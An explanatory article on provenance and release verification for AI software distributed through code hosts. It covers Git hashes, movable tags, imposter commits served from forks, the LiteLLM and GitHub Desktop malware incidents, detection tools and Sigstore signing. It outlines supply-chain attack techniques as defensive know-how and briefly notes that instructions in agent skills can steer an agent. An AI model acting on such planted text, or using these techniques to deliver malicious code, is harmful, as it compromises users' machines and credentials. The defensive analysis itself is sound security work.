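# Provenance and release verification for AI models, plugins and agents distributed through code hosts

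## How code hosts name, store and release files

Release verification means checking, before running software, that its files are the ones its maintainers published. Provenance is the history of those files, meaning the source they came from and the build process that turned that source into something a computer can run. A code host, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, is a site that stores repositories and serves them to the public. A repository is a project's files together with their history. Both verification and provenance matter for AI because people install models, plugins and agents by naming a repository and a version on a code host. The installer fetches whatever that repository name and version point to at that moment, which may be something the maintainers never published.

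Version 1.107.0 of `litellm`, released on 21 October 2026, contained malware. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to many language models, and developers install it from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Its real source is on GitHub under BerriAI/litellm. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an attacker changed the project's release pipeline that morning to take its source from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike with an extra hyphen. The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, followed six minutes later. The incident also affected the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` on the image registry Docker Hub, so a user who hadn't specified a version could get the malware too. PyPI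 quarantined the package at 13:23, and the Docker labels were clean or gone by 14:20.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM's own account of the break-in (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces it to a master key accidentally committed to a public repository in May. The team overwrote the commit but never revoked the key. In October the attacker used the key to get a GitHub token with an organization owner's rights, and used that token to get tokens belonging to two engineers. A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier the same week, the company had relaxed that rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, which the attacker could now do with the two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. A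 developer installing the package could not see any of this, because the package name was correct and the project's real pipeline had published the file.

### Commits and hashes

GitHub and Hugging Face build on Git, a program that records the history of a set of files. *Cross-fork object sharing in git (is not a bug)*, an explainer on the Linux kernel developers' blog site, describes Git's three kinds of object. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree is a directory listing that connects file names to blobs. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project and includes the hash of the commit before it.

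A hash is a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from any amount of data. Git's usual function, SHA-1, gives 160 bits, which people write as 40 hexadecimal digits. In outline:

commit hash = H(tree hash, parent hash, author, committer, dates, message)

Changing one character in a file changes the blob's hash, which changes the tree's hash, the commit's hash and the hash of every later commit. A commit hash therefore identifies exactly one commit and all the history behind it. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git has since adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects that kind of attack, and none of the deceptions in the cases below required breaking the hash.

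### Names that move and names that do not

The hypothetical repository `fern-lab/tagger` holds a small AI program for sorting email. The part before the slash, `fern-lab`, is the namespace, which is the account or organization that owns the repository. The repository's history has three commits, with hashes beginning `3f1c`, `8a40` and `c97e`.

A branch is a label for the newest commit on a line of work, and it moves forward whenever someone pushes (uploads) a new commit to it. A tag is a readable label, such as `v1.1`, that points to one commit and usually marks a version. Git has lightweight tags, which are just a name and a hash, and annotated tags, which are separate objects that record the tagger's name, a date and a message and can include a signature. A commit is reachable if following history back from a branch or tag leads to it. All three commits here are reachable from the branch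 `main`.

| Name | What it leads to | Can it change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full hash beginning `c97e` | One commit and its history | No |
| `main` (branch) | The newest commit on the main line | Yes, with every push |
| `v1.1` as a lightweight tag | Commit `c97e` | Yes, by default |
| `v1.1` as an annotated tag | A tag object that names `c97e` | The object cannot, the label can |
| Release 1.1 | The tag, notes and attached files | Yes, unless it is an immutable release |
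| `tagger-linux`, attached to the release | Whatever program a maintainer uploaded | Yes, unless it is an immutable release |
| File hash of `tagger-linux` | Exactly that file | No |
| `fern-lab` (namespace) | Whoever holds the account name now | Yes |

Suppose a thief gets one maintainer's password, adds a commit `d05b` and moves `v1.1` onto it. A build script that fetches `fern-lab/tagger` at `v1.1` now receives `d05b`, although nobody has edited the script. A script that fetches by the full hash of `c97e` still receives `c97e`. Pinning means naming a dependency by its commit hash or file hash instead of by a tag or branch.

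In May 2026, an attacker with a leaked GitHub token rewrote every tag in four translation packages for the web framework Laravel within 90 minutes, including 502 in a single repository, according to Laravel Badge. An account on the technology site Habr, based on the audit logs, describes how the attacker deleted the tags and recreated them on a new commit, leaving the old commits untouched. Packagist, the index PHP programmers use to install these packages, reads the tags and directs the installer to GitHub rather than hosting the code itself. As Laravel Badge explains, the repository address and version number on Packagist therefore stayed the same.

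A fork is another user's copy of a repository, which that user can change without the original maintainer's consent. Strangers usually contribute to a project through forks. For example, the user `mallory` forks `fern-lab/tagger`, adds commit `e6b2` to the fork and opens a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge it. The commit becomes part of the project's history only if they do.

GitHub shares storage between forks, and Chainguard's *What the fork?* demonstrates that anyone who knows the hash of a commit that exists only in a fork can fetch it through the parent repository. The *Fork Commit Detector* from ramimac.me calls this a fork commit, and calls it an imposter commit when someone uses it to pass off content as part of the official project. If a script pins `fern-lab/tagger` to the full hash of `e6b2`, which exists only in a fork, it gets exactly the content behind that hash under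 the name of maintainers who have never seen it.

A release is a version published on a code host, made of a tag, notes and often downloadable files. GitHub generates archives of the source from the tag, but the other files are uploaded separately, and Git does not link them to the commit. The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool on most Linux systems, depended on this because the script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the repository. Markovic (2026) reported in *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* that in October 2026 an attacker used a developer's GitHub account to put information-stealing malware into five releases of the command-line tool of OVHcloud, a cloud company.

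Many projects publish checksums, which are hashes of the files, next to their downloads. Checksums catch damaged transfers but help much less against an intruder, since whoever can replace the file on a release page can usually replace its checksum too. Checksums can also be left out by mistake. In a mirrored copy of the notes for *git-ai-project/git-ai v1.3.5-next-31f33dc*, a release of a tool for programmers who work with AI coding assistants, the text under the checksum heading is the unexecuted command that should have inserted them.

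### Author names, signatures and the "verified" badge

A commit's hash covers the author's name but does not verify it. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit dated 9 January 2026 that GitHub displays under `actions/checkout`, a component that many build scripts use to fetch source code. The page credits Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, and links to his account, but he did not write the commit. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the user's own computer and checks neither. GitHub then matches the address to a registered account and adds the link. The user can also enter any date and message. In this case, the message imitated a routine bug fix and included a made-up pull request reference.

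A change reaches a code host through three roles: the author writes it, the committer records it as a commit, and the pusher uploads it. Only the pusher has to log in. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues tested this for *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, a 2025 security conference paper, by pushing a commit in the name of GitHub's own update bot. GitHub displayed it like a genuine one. They also found that a mismatch between the roles is of little use as a warning, because mismatches are common. Of the 437,211 commits they collected from 7,546 repositories in 2024, only 30.1% had the same account in all three roles, and code review, bots and mirrored projects account for much of the rest.

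A digital signature ties the commit to a key instead of a typed name. The signer keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. Signing software hashes the commit's contents, including the names and the message, and uses the private key to sign that hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact content. GitHub checks the signature against keys users have uploaded to their accounts, and shows a "Verified" badge if the signature and email address match.

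GitHub's "Verified" badge is useful, but it shows only that a commit was signed with a key on file with GitHub. It doesn't show that the right person still controls the key or that the code is good. GitHub uses its own key to sign edits that users make in the browser, so a thief who has taken over an account can get the badge without stealing a key.

A missing badge also raises little suspicion, because most commits have none. Holtgrave and colleagues examined nearly 26 million commits in 50,328 widely used projects and found signatures on 15.7%. GitHub had made almost three-quarters of those signatures with the key it uses for commits made in the browser. Of the committers, 95.4% had never signed anything, and 72.1% of projects had no signed commits. Signing is becoming more common, and about half of new commits in 2023 were signed, but only 0.2% of the projects had every commit signed.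 GitHub's vigilant mode marks unsigned commits under a user's name as "Unverified", but each user has to switch it on, and it protects only that user's name.

### From the repository to running code

AI software reaches users by several routes, most of which start at a code host. Python packages such as LiteLLM go through PyPI, and ready-made services ship as container images. Models come from model hubs, which are code hosts specialized in model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and the code that loads them. Hugging Face is the largest hub. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI install plugins from repositories. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) reported a flaw in all four that let a repository's owner replace a plugin even after the user had pinned it. Agents also load skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for performing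 a task. All of these depend on build scripts, which fetch other people's components by repository and tag and often run with access to the project's passwords.

Few people see the full list of what they install. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total was 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

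Downloading a file is harmless in itself, but installing software usually means running some of it. The git-ai release notes, for example, give a common kind of one-line command that downloads an install script and runs it immediately in the computer's command interpreter. Code in other packages runs only when a program uses them. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the Python package for accessing Mistral AI's models, and its malware ran whenever a program imported the package. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two files in that release that Python executes every time it starts, so any Python program in the same environment set off the malware, even if it never imported LiteLLM.

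Loading a model can also run code, because some formats for storing weights allow executable instructions. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that took over machines in this way. Even the plain text in a skill may be unsafe, since an agent may act on written instructions much as a computer runs a script.

### Four questions a check can answer

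"Verified" is a vague word for software, because different checks establish different facts. It helps to keep four questions apart:

1. **Who published this?** A login, a signature or the namespace bears on the answer.
2. **Is it part of the project's own history?** That depends on whether the commit is reachable from the official repository's branches or tags.
3. **Which build produced it?** A provenance attestation can answer this. It is a signed record of which source and which build process produced a file.
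4. **Is it harmless?** Only examining the software or watching it run bears on this, and neither is conclusive.

LiteLLM had two malicious episodes in 2026, and each would fail a different verification check. On 24 March someone uploaded malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*. The company suspected that the attacker had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, and its *Security Update* reports that no malicious code had entered the main branch. Anyone who inspected the repository would have found it clean, and PyPI would have listed the usual publisher, but the packages had not come from that source code. A build record could have exposed the discrepancy if the project had published such records and the user's installer had required one.

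In October that remedy would have been much weaker. LiteLLM's security director, chief executive and chief technology officer write in *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* that their own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The publisher and build system were the right ones, but the source came from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. To notice, a user would have had to compare the repository name in the build record with the real name.

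A maintainer may have merged malicious code, by mistake or on purpose, even when the publisher, history and build have all been verified, and an unsigned commit in a stranger's fork may be a good bug fix.

Builds are even harder to verify for model weights than for ordinary software, where users can sometimes repeat the build and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can yet repeat a model's training and get the same file bit for bit, so a matching hash confirms only that a download is the file the publisher meant to offer, not that the model was trained as the publisher describes.

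## Fork commits shown under an official repository's address

An outsider with a free GitHub account can make a commit appear under an official project's address by adding it to a fork. This requires no write access to the project, and its maintainers may never find out.

### One store for the original and its forks

In Git's terms, blobs, trees and commits are objects, while branches and tags are refs. A blog post, hikari.noyu.me's *GitHub private repo access control can be circumvented in certain cases* (2020), explains that when someone forks a repository, GitHub copies the refs but keeps the objects of both repositories in a shared store. GitHub calls the original and all its forks a repository network. With the example project `fern-lab/tagger`, the sequence is:

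1. The user `mallory` forks `fern-lab/tagger`. The fork gets its own copies of the labels `main` and `v1.1`, but no separate copy of the content.
2. `mallory` pushes commit `e6b2` to the fork. The new objects go into the shared store. The fork's `main` moves to `e6b2`, while `fern-lab`'s own `main` stays at `c97e`.
3. Someone requests commit `e6b2` from `fern-lab/tagger`. GitHub looks the hash up in the shared store, finds it and returns the commit.

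Step 3 doesn't check whether `e6b2` is reachable from one of `fern-lab`'s own branches or tags, which are the only record of what the maintainers accepted. The commit itself can't show whether they accepted it, because it contains no repository name.

Someone who only clones `fern-lab/tagger` is safe from `e6b2`. The kernel developers' explainer, *Cross-fork object sharing in git (is not a bug)*, explains that in an ordinary clone or pull, the server sends only objects that belong to the repository, and the user's Git program checks how they connect. The problem arises when someone requests a commit by its hash, as pinning does.

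According to GitHub's *Forks* help page, a deleted fork's commits can remain accessible through the rest of the repository network. The link can therefore still work after an attacker deletes the fork, or even the account.

Forks share data mostly to save storage. When the kernel developers' explainer appeared, the Linux kernel had about 41,100 forks on GitHub, and one well-compressed copy took roughly 3 GB. Separate copies would have needed about 125 TB for that one project. Sharing also makes pull requests convenient, since a maintainer can download a stranger's proposed change from the project's own address.

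GitHub has known about the side effect since at least April 2020, when it received a report, described in a post on hikari.noyu.me, of a version that affected private repositories. The owner of a private project could still read new commits in a collaborator's private fork after the collaborator had revoked the owner's access, and even after the fork was gone. The owner needed a commit hash, but GitHub's web pages accepted abbreviations as short as four characters, so 65,536 attempts would cover every possibility. GitHub replied that this was a known issue and "an accepted low risk".

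Public projects have no secret code to leak, but an attacker can still use a fork to make their own commit appear under the official repository's name. The attacker then has to get somebody to open or install that commit by its hash, and the attacks since 2020 differ mostly in how the attackers did this.

### The false commit in github/dmca

The first widely noticed case was a prank in 2020. After GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, a user made what looked like GitHub's own source code appear in `github/dmca`, the repository where GitHub publishes the copyright takedown notices it receives. The commit message began "felt cute, might put gh source code on dmca repo", and the commit carried the date 4 November 2020 and the name and email address of Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive.

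According to Chainguard, some press coverage speculated that someone had broken into GitHub, but GitHub confirmed that nobody had. The files were a version of GitHub Enterprise Server, which GitHub had already distributed to customers to run on their own machines.

The user behind the prank entered Friedman's name in Git's settings and relied on the shared store to make the commit appear at the official repository's address. When Chainguard later fetched the commit from `github/dmca`, the fetch downloaded nearly five times as much data as the whole official repository contains.

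GitHub now displays a warning above any commit that belongs to none of the repository's branches, but only on its website. Chainguard fetched a commit from a fork with Git's command-line program and through GitHub's API, the interface that other programs use, and neither showed where the commit came from.

### Build scripts that trust the name

A build script won't see the banner that a person might notice on a web page. GitHub Actions runs build scripts, which GitHub calls workflows. A workflow can include a reusable component, called an action, with a line such as `uses: actions/checkout@` followed by a tag or a hash. GitHub's *Secure use* guide warns that one malicious action could read every secret configured for the repository and may be able to change the repository itself.

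On 7 September 2022 Chainguard found that a workflow naming a parent repository would run a commit from a fork. It also found that this bypassed a setting that organizations use to limit their workflows to actions from trusted sources, such as GitHub or the organization itself. Chainguard pinned `actions/checkout`, which GitHub owns, to a hash that existed only in a fork. GitHub Actions treated the commit as GitHub's own and ran it, though no maintainer of `actions/checkout` had reviewed it. Chainguard reported the flaw the next day and published it after 180 days, under the bug bounty program's rules.

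To exploit this, an attacker has to get the hash into the victim's workflow, most obviously through a pull request. A reviewer sees the correct owner, the correct repository and 40 characters that look like any other hash. Security guides recommend replacing tags with hashes, so the change can look like a security improvement. In the discussion GitHub opened about its security plans in 2026, one user warned that accepting such a pull request from someone who appears to be helping can leave a project worse off than keeping the tag.

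By the time Chainguard published, GitHub had already blocked an easier attack by no longer letting workflows name an action by an abbreviated hash. Seven hexadecimal digits allow about 268 million combinations, few enough for an attacker to keep generating fork commits until one starts with the same digits as a genuine commit, which isn't feasible for all 40 digits. A workflow that used only the seven digits might then have fetched the attacker's commit.

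GitHub responded to the report by changing its documentation, which now tells people who choose a hash to verify that it comes from the action's repository and not from a fork. The advice is correct, but users have to do the check themselves. GitHub (2025) later added a setting that lets administrators require a full hash for every action. This protects against moved tags but not against fork commits, because they have full hashes too.

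Chainguard knew of no attacks when it published, although it had not searched exhaustively. That has since changed. ramimac.me's detector lists known fork commits under `actions/checkout` and two repositories of the security company Aqua Security. The Hacker News' webinar notice *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (November 2026) described attackers using trust in pinned hashes to disguise malicious commits.

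### Packages installed straight from a repository

Package managers have the same weakness. npm and Bun (for JavaScript) and pip (for Python) usually download packages from an index, but they also accept a GitHub address and a commit hash, which lets users install a fix before the maintainers release it. Eriksen's *The Fork Awakens*, an open letter to GitHub from the security company Aikido in late 2025, shows that such an address can name a trusted organization and still deliver code from an attacker's fork.

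Eriksen points out that package managers use GitHub's API, whose responses don't flag commits that exist only in a fork, so the installer has no warning to show users. GitHub's website does show a warning, so GitHub has the information. Eriksen says attackers had already exploited the missing warning, including in the Shai-Hulud attacks on npm packages, and the malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 also relied on a dependency that pointed to a fork commit.

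A user can install code from such an address without typing it, because a package can list a Git address among its dependencies and the installer follows it automatically. In July 2026 GitHub, which owns npm, reported that npm version 12 would disable dependencies from Git addresses and other remote URLs by default. This blocks such installs for npm users who keep the default, whether or not the commit comes from a fork, but it doesn't affect pip.

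### The GitHub Desktop campaign

Attackers had used forks to spread malware long before, but generally under the forks' own names. In a 2022 workshop paper also titled *What the Fork?*, Cao and Dolan-Gavitt scanned 68,879 forks of 35 cryptocurrency projects and found malware in 26, including 12 that had it in their release files. One fork belonged to the account `nicehashe`, which imitated the real `nicehash`. A careful user might notice the extra letter, but would see no misspelling when a fork commit appears under the parent's address.

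In August 2025 attackers combined that address with paid advertising. The target was GitHub Desktop, GitHub's own application for working with repositories. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* traces the campaign, which the security company uncovered on 19 August, to a sponsored result at the top of Google searches for the program. Webb (2026), in *Revisiting GPUGate*, reconstructs how the attackers prepared it:

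1. They created a throwaway account and forked the official repository, `desktop/desktop`.
2. In the fork they edited the README, the introductory text that GitHub displays on a project's page, so that its download link led to their own installer.
3. They advertised the address of that commit under `desktop/desktop`.

Anyone who clicked the ad arrived at the real github.com, on a page showing the project's real name, star count and contributors. GitHub's yellow warning appeared at the top, but the ad's link ended in an anchor, a suffix that makes the browser jump to a particular heading, so visitors landed at the download section below the warning. The download link then took them to a lookalike domain.

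Windows users got a program that installed further malware, and Mac users got AMOS, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency data. The installer was hard to analyze because it used the computer's graphics processor and failed on the virtual machines researchers usually use, which often lack the necessary drivers. Arctic Wolf thought the graphics processor computed the key that unlocked the malware. Webb ran the installer on a physical machine and found that this computation never worked and the real key was all zeros, so the graphics code served mainly to block and mislead analysts.

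Arctic Wolf saw victims only in Western Europe, mostly in information technology. Webb's employer, the Japanese company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, also found infections in Japan and says the campaign peaked in September and October 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, had been following the campaign since early August, and that the attackers deleted their GitHub accounts after making the commits.

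GitHub said on 9 September 2025 that it knew of the problem and was taking measures, but Webb could still reproduce the trick on 29 December. Webb advises users to download installers from a project's releases page. That would have worked here, because a fork cannot alter the parent's releases, but it would not have helped against the OVHcloud attacker, who had a developer's account.

Attackers could once get an official-looking address even more easily by attaching a file to a GitHub comment, because the file's address began with the owner and name of the repository where they were commenting. In April 2024 the news site BleepingComputer reported that attackers were spreading malware this way from addresses under Microsoft's repositories. The file stayed online even if they deleted the comment or never posted it, so the maintainers had nothing to see or remove. GitHub now gives new attachments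 addresses that start with `user-attachments` instead of a project's name.

### Testing whether a commit is reachable

Users can run the commit check that GitHub omits. Chainguard released a small tool for it, *clank* (2023), and zizmor, a widely used scanner for workflow files, adopted the method and added shortcuts.

Let H(x) be the set made up of commit x and every commit that comes before it in its history. A pinned commit c is part of a repository's history if c is in H(r) for at least one commit r at the end of a branch or tag. GitHub can compare any two commits, and the comparison yields two numbers:

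a = number of commits in H(c) that are not in H(r)

b = number of commits in H(r) that are not in H(c)

If a is 0, the official history already contains the pinned commit c and all its ancestors. GitHub labels the result "identical" when b is also 0 and "behind" when b is above 0. If a is above 0, this branch or tag does not contain c, and the tool has to check the next one.

clank makes these comparisons one after another. They are slow, so zizmor leaves them until last:

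1. Read the owner, repository and hash from the workflow. If the workflow uses a branch or tag instead of a hash, skip it.
2. List the repository's branches and tags. If one of them points directly at the hash, the commit passes.
3. Otherwise, query an undocumented GitHub service, the one behind GitHub's own web pages, for the branches and tags that contain the commit. If there are any, it passes. If the list is empty, report an imposter commit.
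4. If the service fails to answer, the hash may name an annotated tag instead of a commit. Find the commit that the tag points to and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. If there is still no answer, compare the commit with every branch and tag. Report an imposter commit if no result is "identical" or "behind".

In `fern-lab/tagger`, the branch `main` and the tag `v1.1` both point to `c97e`, whose parent is `8a40`. Suppose also that the maintainers wrote their latest change on a temporary branch as commit `b311`, squashed it into `c97e` when they merged it, and deleted the branch. Comparing four possible pins with `main` gives:

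| Pinned commit | Origin | a | b | GitHub's label | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `c97e` | Newest commit on `main` | 0 | 0 | Identical | Passes |
| `8a40` | Earlier commit on `main` | 0 | 1 | Behind | Passes |
| `e6b2` | `mallory`'s fork, built on `c97e` | 1 | 0 | Ahead | Reported |
| `b311` | Maintainers' deleted branch, built on `8a40` | 1 | 1 | Diverged | Reported |

The last row is a false alarm. Suzuki describes this case in *Impostor Commits の検出方法*, a Japanese note on how the tools work, and suspects that no method can distinguish such a commit from one made in a fork. Once the branch is gone, both commits are objects in the shared store. ramimac.me lists other innocent causes, such as unmerged pull requests and branches whose history a maintainer rewrote. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove an attack.

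The check can also miss an attack, because a fork commit becomes reachable as soon as someone with write access points a tag at it. This happened to the action tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025. StepSecurity's *Triaging action uses imposter commit* describes a check that looks only at branches, which would still flag that commit. This check raises more false alarms, since some projects tag releases that are on no branch.

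A comment in zizmor's code describes the final step of the check as "ludicrously slow", because a repository with thousands of branches or tags can require thousands of requests. zizmor skips the check when it runs offline or without a GitHub access token, so a clean report from such a run doesn't rule out imposter commits. When zizmor does find one, it offers to replace the bad hash with the project's highest-numbered version tag. This brings the user back to official code but no longer pins it to a specific commit.

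### Should GitHub refuse these requests?

The kernel developers' explainer argues that sharing objects between forks is not a security bug. Normal Git operations never mix one fork's commits into another, and checking every request would take a lot of computation, because a server may have to search the whole history from the newest commit backwards to find out whether a single file belongs to a repository. Anyone could bring the server down with a handful of such requests.

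That is a good argument for shared storage and for not checking individual files, but a much weaker one for not checking whole commits. According to the same explainer, Git can now build commit graphs, which index which commits precede which, and this made GitHub's web warning possible. GitHub can evidently run the check when someone visits a web page.

Eriksen asks for the same check in the API, as an optional "strict" parameter that would make a request fail if the commit existed only in a fork. In the 2026 discussion about GitHub's plans, several users wanted a firmer rule for workflows, under which a repository name and hash would resolve only to commits in that repository.

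Refusing every fork commit would break some legitimate workflows that run today. OpenSSF Scorecard is a tool that rates the security practices of open-source projects. In its *Dangerous Workflows* thread, a commenter reports that systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, had pinned a commit missing from the official repository, with no malice involved. The same commenter later found another missing commit in systemd's workflows, this time proposed by Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping dependencies up to date.

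Those examples are a reason to prefer an optional check to a sudden ban. They also show why users need help, since even people who let GitHub's tool choose the hash can end up with one whose origin they can't identify. But the check can be slow for outsiders to run at scale. In the Scorecard thread, Chainguard offered to add its test to Scorecard, but the plan stalled because two extra API calls for every action would have slowed the project's weekly scan of many repositories. One participant asked whether GitHub could provide the answer through its API.

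GitHub has mostly worked on related problems. In March, GitHub (2026) announced that it would lock workflow dependencies to commit hashes. This stops a dependency from changing later, but if the first hash came from a fork, the lock preserves the fork's code. The Hacker News makes a similar point about the new lockfiles in its November notice, which describes the provenance risk as unresolved. GitHub's July summary of its defenses includes one change that concerns forks. In commonly exploited situations, `actions/checkout` no longer downloads code from an outsider's pull request, which protects projects that would otherwise run a contributor's code with access to their passwords. The summary lists no rule against pinning a fork commit under the parent repository's name.

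### What a signature leaves open

After the `github/dmca` prank, GitHub recommended that users sign their commits. Signing helps against false names. If Friedman had been known to sign every commit, an unsigned one in Friedman's name would have looked suspicious. But few people sign. Vanderbilt University's *Who's Pushing the Code* (2025) summarizes a 2025 study which found that users consider signing inconvenient. The researchers also examined 12.5 million commits and concluded that impersonation is hard to detect because GitHub records it the same way as ordinary collaboration.

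Even if every commit were signed, the signatures would not show which repository a commit belongs to, because the signed contents don't include a repository name. If `mallory` signs `e6b2` with a key registered to that account, the signature is valid even when GitHub serves the commit under `fern-lab/tagger`. Anyone who checks only for a "Verified" badge will accept the commit.

Comparing the signer with a list of `fern-lab`'s maintainers would stop `mallory`, but not every fork commit, because maintainers have forks too. A maintainer might sign an unfinished experiment in a personal fork and abandon it when a colleague finds a security hole. An attacker could then persuade someone to pin that commit, which has a maintainer's genuine signature even though the project never accepted it.

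GitHub signs browser edits with the same key for every user and every repository. A rule that accepts this key therefore accepts browser edits made in any fork, while a rule that rejects it also rejects many legitimate merges. Chainguard concludes that signatures could expose imposter commits only if they came from an identity that was specific to the repository and that nobody could use in a fork. It suggests that trusted releasers use such an identity to sign the project's release tags.

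## Signatures and provenance records for packages and models

Between 2022 and 2025, package indexes and some model publishers adopted a kind of signature that, unlike a Git signature, can identify the repository whose build workflow produced it.

### Signing without a long-lived key

With ordinary signatures, maintainers have to protect a private key for years, and users have to find and verify the matching public key. If someone steals the private key, the maintainers have to persuade everyone to switch to a new one. Sigstore, an open-source project with contributions from Google, Red Hat, Chainguard, GitHub and Purdue University, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Its developers call this keyless signing, although it briefly uses a key.

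Suppose `fern-lab/tagger` has a GitHub Actions workflow, `release.yml`, that builds version 1.1 and signs the finished file. Following the process in Sigstore's documentation:

1. The signing program creates a private key and a public key in memory.
2. It gets an identity token from GitHub. This is a signed message in a format called OpenID Connect, which websites also use for "Sign in with Google" buttons. A workflow's token identifies the workflow and its repository, while a person's token usually contains an email address.
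3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the workflow's identity to the public key.
4. The program hashes the file, signs the hash with the private key and destroys that key.
5. It adds the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Rekor records the time.

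Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022), an explainer from a security company that later helped build PyPI's signing system, points out that the private signing key never leaves memory and is never reused, which leaves a thief very little to steal.

The log is necessary because the certificate soon expires. Someone who downloads `tagger` a year later needs the log's timestamp to check whether the certificate was valid when `tagger` was signed.

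Let f be the file, s its signature and C the certificate, which contains a public key K, an identity and a period of validity from t₁ to t₂. Let t be the time in the log. A full verification has four parts:

1. s is a valid signature on H(f) under the key K.
2. C comes from a Sigstore service that the user trusts.
3. The log contains the signature, and t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂.
4. identity(C) = the identity the user expects.

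### A valid signature from the wrong signer

The first three parts establish only that somebody signed the file. The user `mallory` can fork `fern-lab/tagger`, add malware and run the same workflow in the fork. Fulcio will issue a genuine certificate for `mallory/tagger`, because that really is the workflow's identity. Only the comparison in part 4 catches the substitution, and it works only as well as the rule the user chooses:

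| Identity in the certificate | No identity rule | Starts with `fern-lab` | Starts with `fern-lab/tagger/` | Exact workflow and tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `release.yml` in `fern-lab/tagger`, run on tag `v1.1` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| `test.yml` in `fern-lab/tagger`, run on an experimental branch | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| `release.yml` in `fern-labs/tagger`, a stranger's account | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
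| `release.yml` in `mallory/tagger` | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

In the third row, a missing slash in the rule is enough to let a lookalike account through.

Sigstore's guide for people who download software advises them to decide in advance which Sigstore service, identity provider (such as GitHub or GitLab) and particular identity they will accept. The service matters because anyone can run one, and a dishonest operator could issue certificates without checking any tokens. In the guide's example, a Java package passes only if its certificate names a workflow in the repository `leplusorg/ristretto`. This rule corresponds to the fourth column of the table, so it would accept a file from any workflow or branch in that repository.

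Users also have to learn the expected identity from somewhere. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends publishing it where only trusted people can make changes, and cites the Python Software Foundation, which lists the release manager's email address for every signed version of Python. It also recommends the project's README, which seems weaker because the attackers in the GitHub Desktop campaign could have listed their own signing identity in the README they faked.

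None of this helps when an attacker controls the expected identity. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio treats a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of ownership, so whoever takes over a maintainer's account or release workflow can get a genuine certificate. Real owners who monitor the public log may notice a signature they didn't make, but users may install the file before anyone reacts.

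### Trusted publishing on npm and PyPI

Build systems have traditionally uploaded packages with a stored password or access token, which anyone who copies it can use. PyPI began supporting an alternative, trusted publishing, in 2023. According to the EuroPython talk summary *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), npm, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby) have since adopted it.

Under trusted publishing, `fern-lab` tells PyPI once that `release.yml` in `fern-lab/tagger` may publish the package. Each time the workflow runs, it presents an identity token like the one Sigstore uses, and PyPI accepts the upload if the token matches the registration. The project no longer has to store an upload password, though a stolen maintainer account remains dangerous if the project still allows uploads by hand.

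With trusted publishing, the package index checks who can upload a file. A provenance attestation stays with the file after upload, so users can run their own checks. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) dates npm's attestations to 2023 and PyPI's to 2024. Both use Sigstore. PyPI had already dropped signatures made with PGP, an older system in which each maintainer manages a long-lived key. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that projects already using trusted publishing usually didn't have to change anything, because PyPI's official publishing action creates the new attestations by default. The index can also verify the attestations itself, whereas users would find it hard to verify the personal keys of thousands of maintainers.

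npm has another signature that is easy to mistake for an attestation. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of the evidence that package indexes publish about releases, notes that npm signs each release with a key belonging to the index. This shows that npm distributed the package, but the index would sign a malicious upload from a stolen account in the same way. npm also names the account that published each release. PyPI names a publisher only if the upload has an attestation.

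### What an attestation contains

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the layered attestation format that Sigstore uses. The innermost layer is a statement that lists files and their hashes. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key that a verifier needs.

For a build record, the statement also describes where the file came from. The fields in this table follow the list in deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, from a service that collects information about open-source packages:

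| Field | Example for `tagger` 1.1 | What to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File name and hash | `tagger-1.1.tar.gz`, hash beginning `70be` | The downloaded file |
| Source repository | `fern-lab/tagger` | The project's real repository |
| Commit | `c97e` | The commit the maintainers released |
| Workflow | `release.yml`, run on tag `v1.1` | The project's usual release workflow |
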